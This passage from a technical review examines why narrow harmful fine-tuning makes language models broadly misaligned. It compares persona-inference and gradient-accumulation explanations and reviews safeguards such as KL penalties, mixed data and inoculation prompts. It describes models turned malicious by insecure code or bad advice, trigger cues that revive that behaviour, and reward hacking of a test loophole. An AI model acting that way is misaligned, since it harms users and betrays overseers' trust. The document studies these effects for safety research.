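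The first step also predicted how far each group of questions would move over 375 steps, with a correlation of almost 0.8. This was mostly because some questions are easier to move under any fine-tuning.

By the end of training, the models trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for the models trained on plain insecure code. Betley and colleagues found the opposite in GPT-4o. The first-step contrast therefore didn't appear in the models' answers.

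### A failed prediction and a weak one

According to Nadaf, the strongest form of the inference account predicts a flat direction, along which the model can change its author while barely worsening its ordinary predictions. The loss grows with the square of the distance near a normal minimum, but with a higher power along a flat direction. The prediction clearly failed, as the measured exponent was 2.001 for the persona directions and 2.002 for random ones. The persona directions also had about seven times the total curvature of the random ones.

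The prediction about spreading bad data over several subjects follows from the joint posterior if authors can also be unreliable in just one subject. Suppose an author has a 1% chance of being unreliable in each subject, independently, and a 0.1% chance of being reckless in general. Once there are enough bad answers in one subject to rule out a careful author, the probability that the author is generally reckless is about 9%. With bad answers in two subjects, it rises to 91%, because two separate flaws are less likely than general recklessness.

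To test this, Nadaf kept the total amount of bad data fixed and spread it over four subjects. The average log-probability of misaligned answers rose by 128.2 nats, compared with 115.6 when four separately trained models were merged and 115.2 with an equally varied harmless dataset. The excess of about 13 nats had the predicted sign but was well below the size Nadaf had set in advance as meaningful.

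The result also depends on the measure. When Nadaf subtracted the change in aligned answers, the mixture was 9.2 nats below the merged model. The share of misaligned answers was 26.9% for four subjects and averaged 15.4% for one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

Nadaf concludes that the results favor inference, on top of a general drift that any fine-tuning causes. All the results come from one 14-billion-parameter model and one fine-tuning method. The model had already been instruction-trained, so the subspace may come from that stage instead of pretraining. The results are good support for a shared representation of the speaker, but weaker support for the claim that fine-tuning weighs evidence as the joint posterior does.

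### Steering persona features

In OpenAI's study of GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a similar representation using a different method. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then added or subtracted each one to see how the answers changed.

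The feature that most strongly controls misalignment is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other influential features concern sarcasm. Some of the models that had learned from rewards to give bad advice mentioned personas such as "AntiGPT" in their reasoning.

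Wang and colleagues suggest that training strengthens these personas because they make the bad answers on the narrow task more probable and so reduce the loss. This is compatible with both accounts. In the inference account, a persona gains weight because it predicts the data well. In the accumulation account, the gradient strengthens any feature that helps with the narrow task, including features that also affect other tasks.

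The effect of steering extends beyond GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open models. Steering with one feature made 62% of one model's answers misaligned, while harmful fine-tuning made at most 35% misaligned in any of the four. Steering with random features had almost no effect.

Different harmful datasets may also act through the same parts of a network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how much each contributed to a misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tuned models. Restoring the original outputs of the top five heads reduced misalignment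 from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, though the test used only nine prompts.

These experiments show that unrelated answers have a common cause inside the network, as the inference account requires, but not that training sets this cause to the value Bayes' rule would give.

### Prompts close to the training data change more

In the example, the pooled evidence gives a 95.8% probability that the author is reckless, whatever the prompt. Real models change more on some prompts than on others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues took 822 user prompts that a model could answer harmfully and used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average received more harmful answers. The correlation between distance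 and harm, calculated on groups of up to 20 prompts, averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied how fine-tuning changes activations. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much of each test prompt's activation lay in the main directions of the training prompts' activations. When this overlap was greater, fine-tuning shifted the test prompt's activation in a way more similar to the training prompts' shifts. At the middle layer, overlap at the last token accounted for 84% of the variation in this similarity, while overlap with random directions accounted for 3%.

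At the final layer, the figure was only 26%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested three combinations of model, training data and test questions, all with Qwen models. A shift in activations is also not itself a harmful answer. Still, both studies fit the accumulation account, in which the effect of an update for one prompt on another depends on how similarly the network represents the two.

A different comparison is harder for the inference account to explain. Suppose fine-tuning only gives an evil persona some weight w. At each prompt,

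rate of harmful answers = (1 − w) × original rate + w × persona's rate

The original rate is close to zero, so harm after fine-tuning should follow the same pattern across prompts as harm from the persona. Li, Dai and colleagues instructed unmodified models to act evil, which allows this comparison. For Gemma-3-27B, harmfulness rose with distance under the evil instruction (correlation 0.69) but fell with distance after fine-tuning on insecure code (−0.84), and no value of w can turn one pattern into the other.

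The persona that training selects might differ from the one in the instruction. It could be, for example, a careless adviser who does the most harm when people ask for advice. For one other model, Olmo-3.1-32B, the two patterns were almost the same (−0.66 and −0.65), so the comparison doesn't rule out persona selection in every model.

Li, Dai and colleagues also found that different training sets can produce different internal changes. In Olmo, the misalignment directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%, while removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.30%. The heads that Haseeb and Tahir found may therefore be shared across advice datasets but not all harmful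 training.

### Damage to the personas themselves

Reweighting changes p(z), the probability of each persona, but not p(y|x,z), the way each persona answers. So a model that has become more likely to choose a bad persona should still play an assigned one as well as before. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested this with 100 assigned personas, including a tour guide specializing in Himalayan plants. Four models answered 30 moral questions as each persona, ten times per question, on a scale from 0 to 5.

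After fine-tuning on insecure code, the models gave extreme answers much more often. For GPT-4o, the share of 0s and 5s rose from 19% to 73%, while fine-tuning on secure code raised it to 48%. Measured consistency across repeated answers to the same question also fell, by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code.

Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse, meaning the model gets worse at telling characters apart and keeping them stable. In one 235-billion-parameter model, the activations for 1,000 characters also varied along fewer directions in the final layers. Reweighting a fixed set of personas predicts none of these changes, but it can still happen alongside them, and Costa and Vicente present collapse as occurring in addition to reweighting.

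Most of the loss of consistency also appears after harmless training, so that part can't be specific to misalignment. Some models also suffered general damage. The smaller Qwen model's coherence score fell from 98.8 to 45.6 after training on secure code and to 51.2 after training on insecure code. GPT-4o gives better evidence because, after training on insecure code, it stayed coherent (95.8) and answered every item correctly on a simple instruction-following test.

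A different persona might also explain the extreme answers, but toxic characters, the obvious candidates, don't match the results. The original models' scores for care and fairness fell when they played such characters, while the models trained on insecure code kept high scores for both.

### Whether any result could count against the account

Domingues and colleagues write that the cause of the broad effects "remains contested". The question is hard to settle partly because defenders of the inference account can adjust it after seeing the results. Vetter and colleagues found web documents that strongly activate the persona features, mostly stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. The result for the web documents is surprising if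 villainous text is evidence of a villainous author. A defender can reply that a story is evidence about its characters, and that the question-and-answer data bears on the assistant because the answers appear in the assistant's place.

That answer is reasonable, and Marks and colleagues treat other awkward cases similarly. When a model contradicts itself or responds to a meaningless string by ignoring its safety training, they suggest it is still simulating the assistant, but badly. They also don't claim that the assistant is one coherent persona or that personas explain everything. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona account doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be. The account leaves so much open that few results could refute it.

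The Bayesian account can also accommodate the uneven effects of training if every prompt has its own latent cause and the causes at similar prompts are correlated. But it then becomes largely a restatement of the accumulation account. For a model that is linear in fixed features, least-squares training with a penalty on the weights gives exactly the average prediction of a Bayesian model whose covariances between prompts are the feature overlaps.

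A stricter version fixes the possible authors and how each one answers, so training can change only their probabilities, through the joint posterior. This version makes predictions that could easily fail, including that the order of the evidence doesn't matter. In supervised training with the example's numbers, each bad answer multiplies the odds that the author is reckless by 0.9/0.02 = 45, and each good answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.98, or about a tenth. It would therefore take about 10,000 good answers to cancel 6,000 bad ones.

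Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code, after 6,000 of insecure code, reduced misalignment to 0.1%. Yet when they mixed good and bad code in one dataset, the model became misaligned with 75% bad examples, although the sequence contained 98%. So the latest examples affect the model far more than they would under the joint posterior. One could assume that the author changes over time, but a network that partly overwrites old updates would behave the same way.

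The strict version therefore has trouble explaining the effect of training order, the pattern of harm across prompts in at least one model, and the results with assigned characters. A looser claim has done better, namely that a model generalizes according to what its training answers imply about their author. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying for example that there were 38 US states. Similar gradients might also produce this, but someone would be more likely to predict it by asking what kind of person uses such names than by knowing only about gradients.

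## Confining a change to the prompts it was meant for

Developers often want a change to affect only the prompts they trained on. The usual KL penalty doesn't ensure this, because it is computed only on those prompts. A model trained on mathematics could start insulting people who ask about cooking without any increase in the penalty. Raising the penalty's coefficient, β, limits spread only indirectly, by making the model change less on the training prompts. Golechha and colleagues saw more misalignment in reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty than in runs with one.

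### Giving other prompts a weight

The direct remedy is a second KL term over prompts outside the training set. Let q(x) be the frequency of each outside prompt and γ the weight of the new term:

J_ext(π) = J(π) − γ Σ_x q(x) KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

If each prompt had its own parameters, the optimum at every outside prompt would be the reference model, and the tilted optima at the training prompts would stay the same. The objective then specifies that the model should not change at the outside prompts, which would otherwise only be a hypothesis.

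A shared network may not reach all these optima, but the average divergence of its best policy on the outside prompts is still bounded. The reference model has zero divergence from itself, so its score on J_ext is its average reward, and the best shared policy must score at least as high. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is therefore 1/γ.

With γ = 10, the limit on the average divergence is 0.1 nats. One prompt in a hundred could still have a divergence of 10 nats. Rare behavior can also change a lot with little divergence, since raising the rate of harmful answers from 0.1% to 5% requires only 0.15 nats.

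There is no guarantee for prompts outside both sets, and protecting one prompt can make another worse. For example, a policy might have two weights, with the logit of response 1 equal to the inner product of the weights and the prompt's features. The reference model gives response 1 a probability of 0.5 on every prompt, and β is 0.5. Only the first prompt below has a reward, which is 1 for response 1.

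| Prompt | Features | Response 1, no outside penalty | Response 1, penalty on the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | (1, 0) | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Protected | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| Unprotected | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.731 | 0.881 |

Training without the outside penalty sets the weights to (2, 0), and adding the penalty changes them to (2, −1.15). This restores the model's original behavior on the protected prompt without hurting the trained one, but it doubles the logit at the unprotected prompt.

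The outside penalty sometimes limits how much the model can learn at the trained prompt. Suppose the policy has only one weight w, and its logit is w at the trained prompt and w/2 at the protected one. With γ = 5, the best compromise gives response 1 a probability of 0.634 at the trained prompt and 0.568 at the protected one. If a model can still learn the task fully under the penalty, the earlier spread was not due to a limit on what the network can represent.

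*Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives an example where a penalty of this kind worked well. A model was trained to explain its own behavior in reply to follow-up questions, with a KL penalty on everything before the question. On held-out transcripts, its divergence from the original model was 0.03, about as much as storing the weights at four-bit precision causes.

In reinforcement learning, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) applies the idea to individual training problems. Some problems get the ordinary GRPO update. On others, where further sharpening seems unsafe, a penalty keeps the model near its original answers. The penalty has to start early because it uses the model's own samples. Once a rare correct approach has almost disappeared, the samples no longer contain it and the penalty can't bring it back.

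### Safeguards during narrow fine-tuning

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several safeguards on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice:

- a KL penalty toward the original model, computed on the fine-tuning examples themselves
- a penalty on changes in the model's internal activations
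- a persona vector, which adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training so that the weights have less reason to move that way
- an inoculation prompt, which tells the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant
- 5% of ordinary instruction data mixed into the training set, either at random or selected

The selected version uses answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, and leaves out refusals. The first two columns of figures below are averages over the four datasets for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with one run per dataset.

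| Safeguard | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned on the trained subject | Algebra with swapped operators | Mathematics after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 37.7% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 87.7% |
| Activation penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 37.7% | not tested |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 39.2% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% | 91.0% |
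| Random ordinary data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 91.3% |
| Selected ordinary data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 38.5% | not tested |

The last two rows are the best evidence about what causes the spread. With a little ordinary data added, the model learned the bad advice as well as before but gave far fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. The network can evidently represent the narrow behavior, so the spread happens because the fine-tuning data alone does not favor the narrow version.

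The KL penalty reduced spread even though it covered only the training prompts. The model also learned less of the trained behavior, but that explains only part of the reduction. On the medical dataset, the log-odds of a misaligned answer to a general question rose by 5.7 without the penalty and by 3.0 with it. On medical questions, they rose by 6.1 without it and by 5.5 with it. The penalty removed about half of the spread and a tenth of the intended change, although the starting rates are too low to measure precisely. Becoming misaligned in general may change more of an answer's wording than the medical error requires, in which case a penalty on the training prompts favors the narrower change.

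This protection may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which misalignment spread again after a little more training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues also found that general misalignment requires a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment, which would explain why training returns to it.

The KL penalty's effect on harmless tasks varied. The model trained with it never learned the algebra task, which swaps the meanings of familiar operators. On questions in Faroese, which the original model also failed completely, the penalized model scored 44.6%, slightly better than the 41.6% from ordinary fine-tuning.

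The persona vector kept the model from improving in the GRPO experiment, because in reinforcement learning the model has to produce good answers itself while the vector is active. Even at a fifth of the strength in the table, accuracy stayed at 66%, its level before training. The experiment measured only whether the model learned mathematics, so it doesn't show which safeguards limit spread when the training signal is a reward.

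*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a model trained on another model's outputs. A strong KL penalty lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 29.6% to 3.6%, but also reduced task accuracy by 12.3 points. Penalizing only movement along one internal direction lowered the rate to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy. In this setup, much of the spread seems to have depended on a direction that was unnecessary for the task.

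### Misalignment that remains near the training data

A model that rarely gives misaligned answers to general questions may still give them on prompts that resemble the harmful training examples. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chat data in different proportions. On the eight usual questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate with only 20% insecure code was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

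The cue can also be a topic. They also trained models on ordinary recipes mixed with fish recipes that contained poison. When 20% of the recipes contained poison, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a question about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

The ordinary data works like the protected prompt in the two-weight example. It corrects the model's behavior on similar prompts, but some of the change remains on prompts closer to the harmful data. In GPT-4o, training on 10,000 ordinary examples after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. The rate with the Python format fell to 0.41%, which was still higher than in the original model.

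### A few hundred examples of good behavior

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested the second KL term more directly in *Selective Generalization*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and limited themselves to about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers to protect its other behavior. They wanted the model to give bad medical advice but behave well everywhere else.

They compared seven methods and plotted success at giving bad medical advice against good behavior on general questions. Varying the strength of a method traces a curve on this plot. No method reached the top right corner, where the ideal model would be. Simply mixing in the protective examples made general behavior slightly worse. Giving these examples more weight improved it, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The two best curves came from a KL penalty on the protective examples and from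 DPO on pairs of good and bad answers. Training longer with the KL penalty improved the trade-off further.

The penalty and the mixture have nearly the same aim if the original model wrote the protective answers, because imitating its answers minimizes KL(π_ref ‖ π) on average. But an example specifies only one token at each position, while the penalty compares the probabilities of all possible tokens. With only a few hundred examples, the model can learn to reproduce the given answers without preserving its behavior on other prompts, a kind of overfitting that Azarbal and colleagues describe. If another model wrote the answers, imitating them also changes the trained model from the first step, whereas the penalty's gradient is zero until the model has drifted.

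Kaczér and colleagues had much more success with mixing, although 5% of their training set is only about 270 examples. The number of examples can't explain the disagreement, but it might come from variety, because their data covered a wide range of requests and Azarbal and colleagues also got better results from a more diverse set.

In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on greatest common divisor problems. In some of the training data, users proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and their answers were always right. The model became better at arithmetic but also learned to confirm wrong answers, even about capital cities and medicine. The protective examples showed the assistant correcting mistakes about capitals. A method related to gradient surgery worked best. It removes the part of each task update that affects the protective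 examples, but results varied widely between runs.

Protection depended on how similar the protective examples were to the prompts. Only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong answers on that topic.

A toy task shows the same dependence. Azarbal and colleagues taught the model to name a color from a point and a trigger word, then changed the colors only for words of positive emotion, such as "happy". Accuracy on all other categories fell from 100% to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training data usually repaired little beyond that word. With five words, the repair began to spread to categories absent from the added data, except when the words described negative emotions. Negative emotion words were also the hardest to protect, probably because the network represents "sad" much as it represents "happy". This fits the idea that similar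 internal features carry the change from one prompt to another.

### Tying a trait to a training prompt

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts instead of the objective. During training, developers add text that asks for the unwanted behavior. They remove this text afterwards, hoping the model will keep what was useful and drop the unwanted behavior.

If each prompt had its own parameters, training on a prompt with the added text would not change the model's behavior on the same prompt without it. This would confine the unwanted behavior perfectly, but the method would be useless because the wanted skill would not carry over either. The method relies on parameter sharing to carry over the skill but not the unwanted trait.

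This could happen in two ways, and the product formula from the fixed-feature model can illustrate both. Suppose training raises the probabilities of a wanted skill and an unwanted trait to 99% when the added text is present, and both start at 1% without it. The table shows what these probabilities are after training when the text is absent, for two overlaps between the two versions of a prompt.

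| Behavior | Probability with the text before training | Result at overlap 0.5 | Result at overlap 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted skill | 1% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Unwanted trait, text has no effect | 1% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Unwanted trait, text already produces it | 90% | 3.2% | 1.3% |

If the text already makes the model show the unwanted trait, training strengthens that trait very little, so little of it carries over. This is the intended effect, and it is limited to that trait. The other effect is a low overlap, which suppresses everything the model learns and could result from any fixed text, whatever its meaning.

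Researchers call this second effect conditionalization. Experiments on seven training setups suggest that it contributes to published results. In five of the setups, an irrelevant text, such as a fact about Venus, weakened at least one learned trait. Fixed inoculation prompts weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait in six setups. Replacing the fixed prompt with many rephrasings restored at least part of the wanted trait in five setups, but it usually restored some of the unwanted trait too.

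With insecure code, rephrasing removed all the benefit of inoculation. But in a setup that taught Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant texts didn't suppress either trait. The experiments used small models and mostly one run per condition, and they don't establish how much of the benefit comes from conditionalization.

The intended effect also requires a prompt that produces the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for bad advice or general misalignment often failed to produce either before training, perhaps because the models refused. This could explain why inoculation was the weakest of the effective safeguards in the 7-billion-parameter model that Kaczér and colleagues tested.

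Khalifa and colleagues tried the method in reinforcement learning. Their training prompts included a sentence that described the loophole in the test file. Two models exploited the loophole in nearly 100% of attempts with the sentence and almost never without it. Either effect in the table could produce this result, and the exploit rate alone can't distinguish them.

A trait confined to one prompt can also appear under others. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model then gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including an instruction to be truth-seeking. In another experiment, they trained the model on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never called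 themselves Hitler. With the training instruction, they nearly always did, and some also did when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

If the model had only learned to obey the original instruction, an instruction with the opposite meaning should not bring back the trait. The trigger seems to depend partly on the words and form that the two instructions share, as we would expect from a kernel between similar prompts.

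Their results also complicate the interpretation of the control in which users request insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on that data behaved well on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing class materials. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect (0.3%). If an innocent reason for the code removed all evidence of a bad author, GPT-4.1 should not have become misaligned in either setting.

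Training a model on its own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning than training on another model's, reduced misalignment in some models. When GPT-4.1 was trained on obviously false trivia answers, the original inoculation prompt brought out misalignment in 11.6% of its responses if the answers were its own, compared with 21.6% if they came from another model. Qwen3-32B showed no clear benefit from training on its own answers.

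*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes using the fixed inoculation prompt only on examples that contain the unwanted trait. Clean examples get varied prompts, including unrelated statements and direct negations of the inoculation prompt. This encourages the model to respond to the prompt's meaning, not just its presence, but developers need to know which examples are clean.

### Sampling at run time

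Hwang and colleagues avoid changing the language model at all. Their method, Agentic Monte Carlo, gives a weight to each of its parallel attempts at a task. If s_t is the state of an attempt after step t, the weight changes by

w_t = w_{t−1} exp(V(s_t) − V(s_{t−1}) + r(s_{t−1})/β)

V(s) = log average of exp(reward from s onward / β)

The average is over the ways the unchanged model might continue. At chosen steps, the method resamples the attempts in proportion to their weights, copying promising ones and dropping poor ones. With enough attempts, the result approaches the tilted optimum for that task.

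The language model's weights never change, so it has no cross-prompt terms. If a developer uses the sampler only for shopping tasks, all other answers stay exactly as they were. The sampler itself still shares parameters across tasks, because one trained network estimates V for all of them. The network's errors on one task can depend on what it learned from others, but they affect only prompts where the sampler runs.

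Exact sampling requires the exact V, but Hwang and colleagues train their network to predict the ordinary future reward instead. This is a good approximation at β = 1, the setting they use. For a state with a 50% chance of success and one with a 10% chance, the exact ratio of weights is 1.59 and the approximate ratio is 1.49. At β = 0.04, the exact ratio would be 5 and the approximate ratio about 22,000, so the sampler would discard the weaker state far too often.

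More attempts can compensate for errors in V if those errors are small enough. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that, in that case, methods of this kind can reach any desired accuracy in time that grows polynomially with the length of the response. Without guidance during generation, the time can grow exponentially. With the exact V, it grows only linearly, according to *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026).

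Hwang and colleagues use 15 attempts per task. On a simulated shopping site, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.159 with one attempt, 0.562 with the best of 15 independent attempts and 0.625 with their method, so most of the gain came from trying 15 times. On a crafting game, GPT-5.1 scored 0.691 with one attempt, 0.889 with the best of 15 independent attempts and 0.790 with their method. The method may have scored lower than independent attempts there because it discarded some attempts that would have succeeded. These scores are for the attempt with the highest reward, so they don't measure how closely the method samples from the tilted optimum.

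*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out that choosing the best attempt generally gives a different distribution from the tilted optimum. In the worked example with three responses, the best of four samples happens to match the tilted optimum for β = 0.5, because all four samples are the rejected response A with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.240, which is also A's probability at the tilted optimum. For a prompt with a 1% pass rate, the best of four passes 3.9% of the time, compared with 6.9% at the tilted optimum for the same β.

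Run-time sampling is cheap to set up but expensive to use. Training the value network took two to three hours on a workstation with two GPUs, while one GRPO model that Hwang and colleagues trained for comparison cost about $700 at cloud prices. Each new task then needs 15 attempts instead of one. With GPT-4.1-mini, this cost about 14 cents per shopping task.

Sampling takes much more computation when solutions are rare. If the unchanged model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a sampler without good guidance needs about 1,000 attempts for every solution it finds. A trained network can learn the strategy on easier problems and apply it to harder ones, as the small transformer did with the hardest symbol puzzles.
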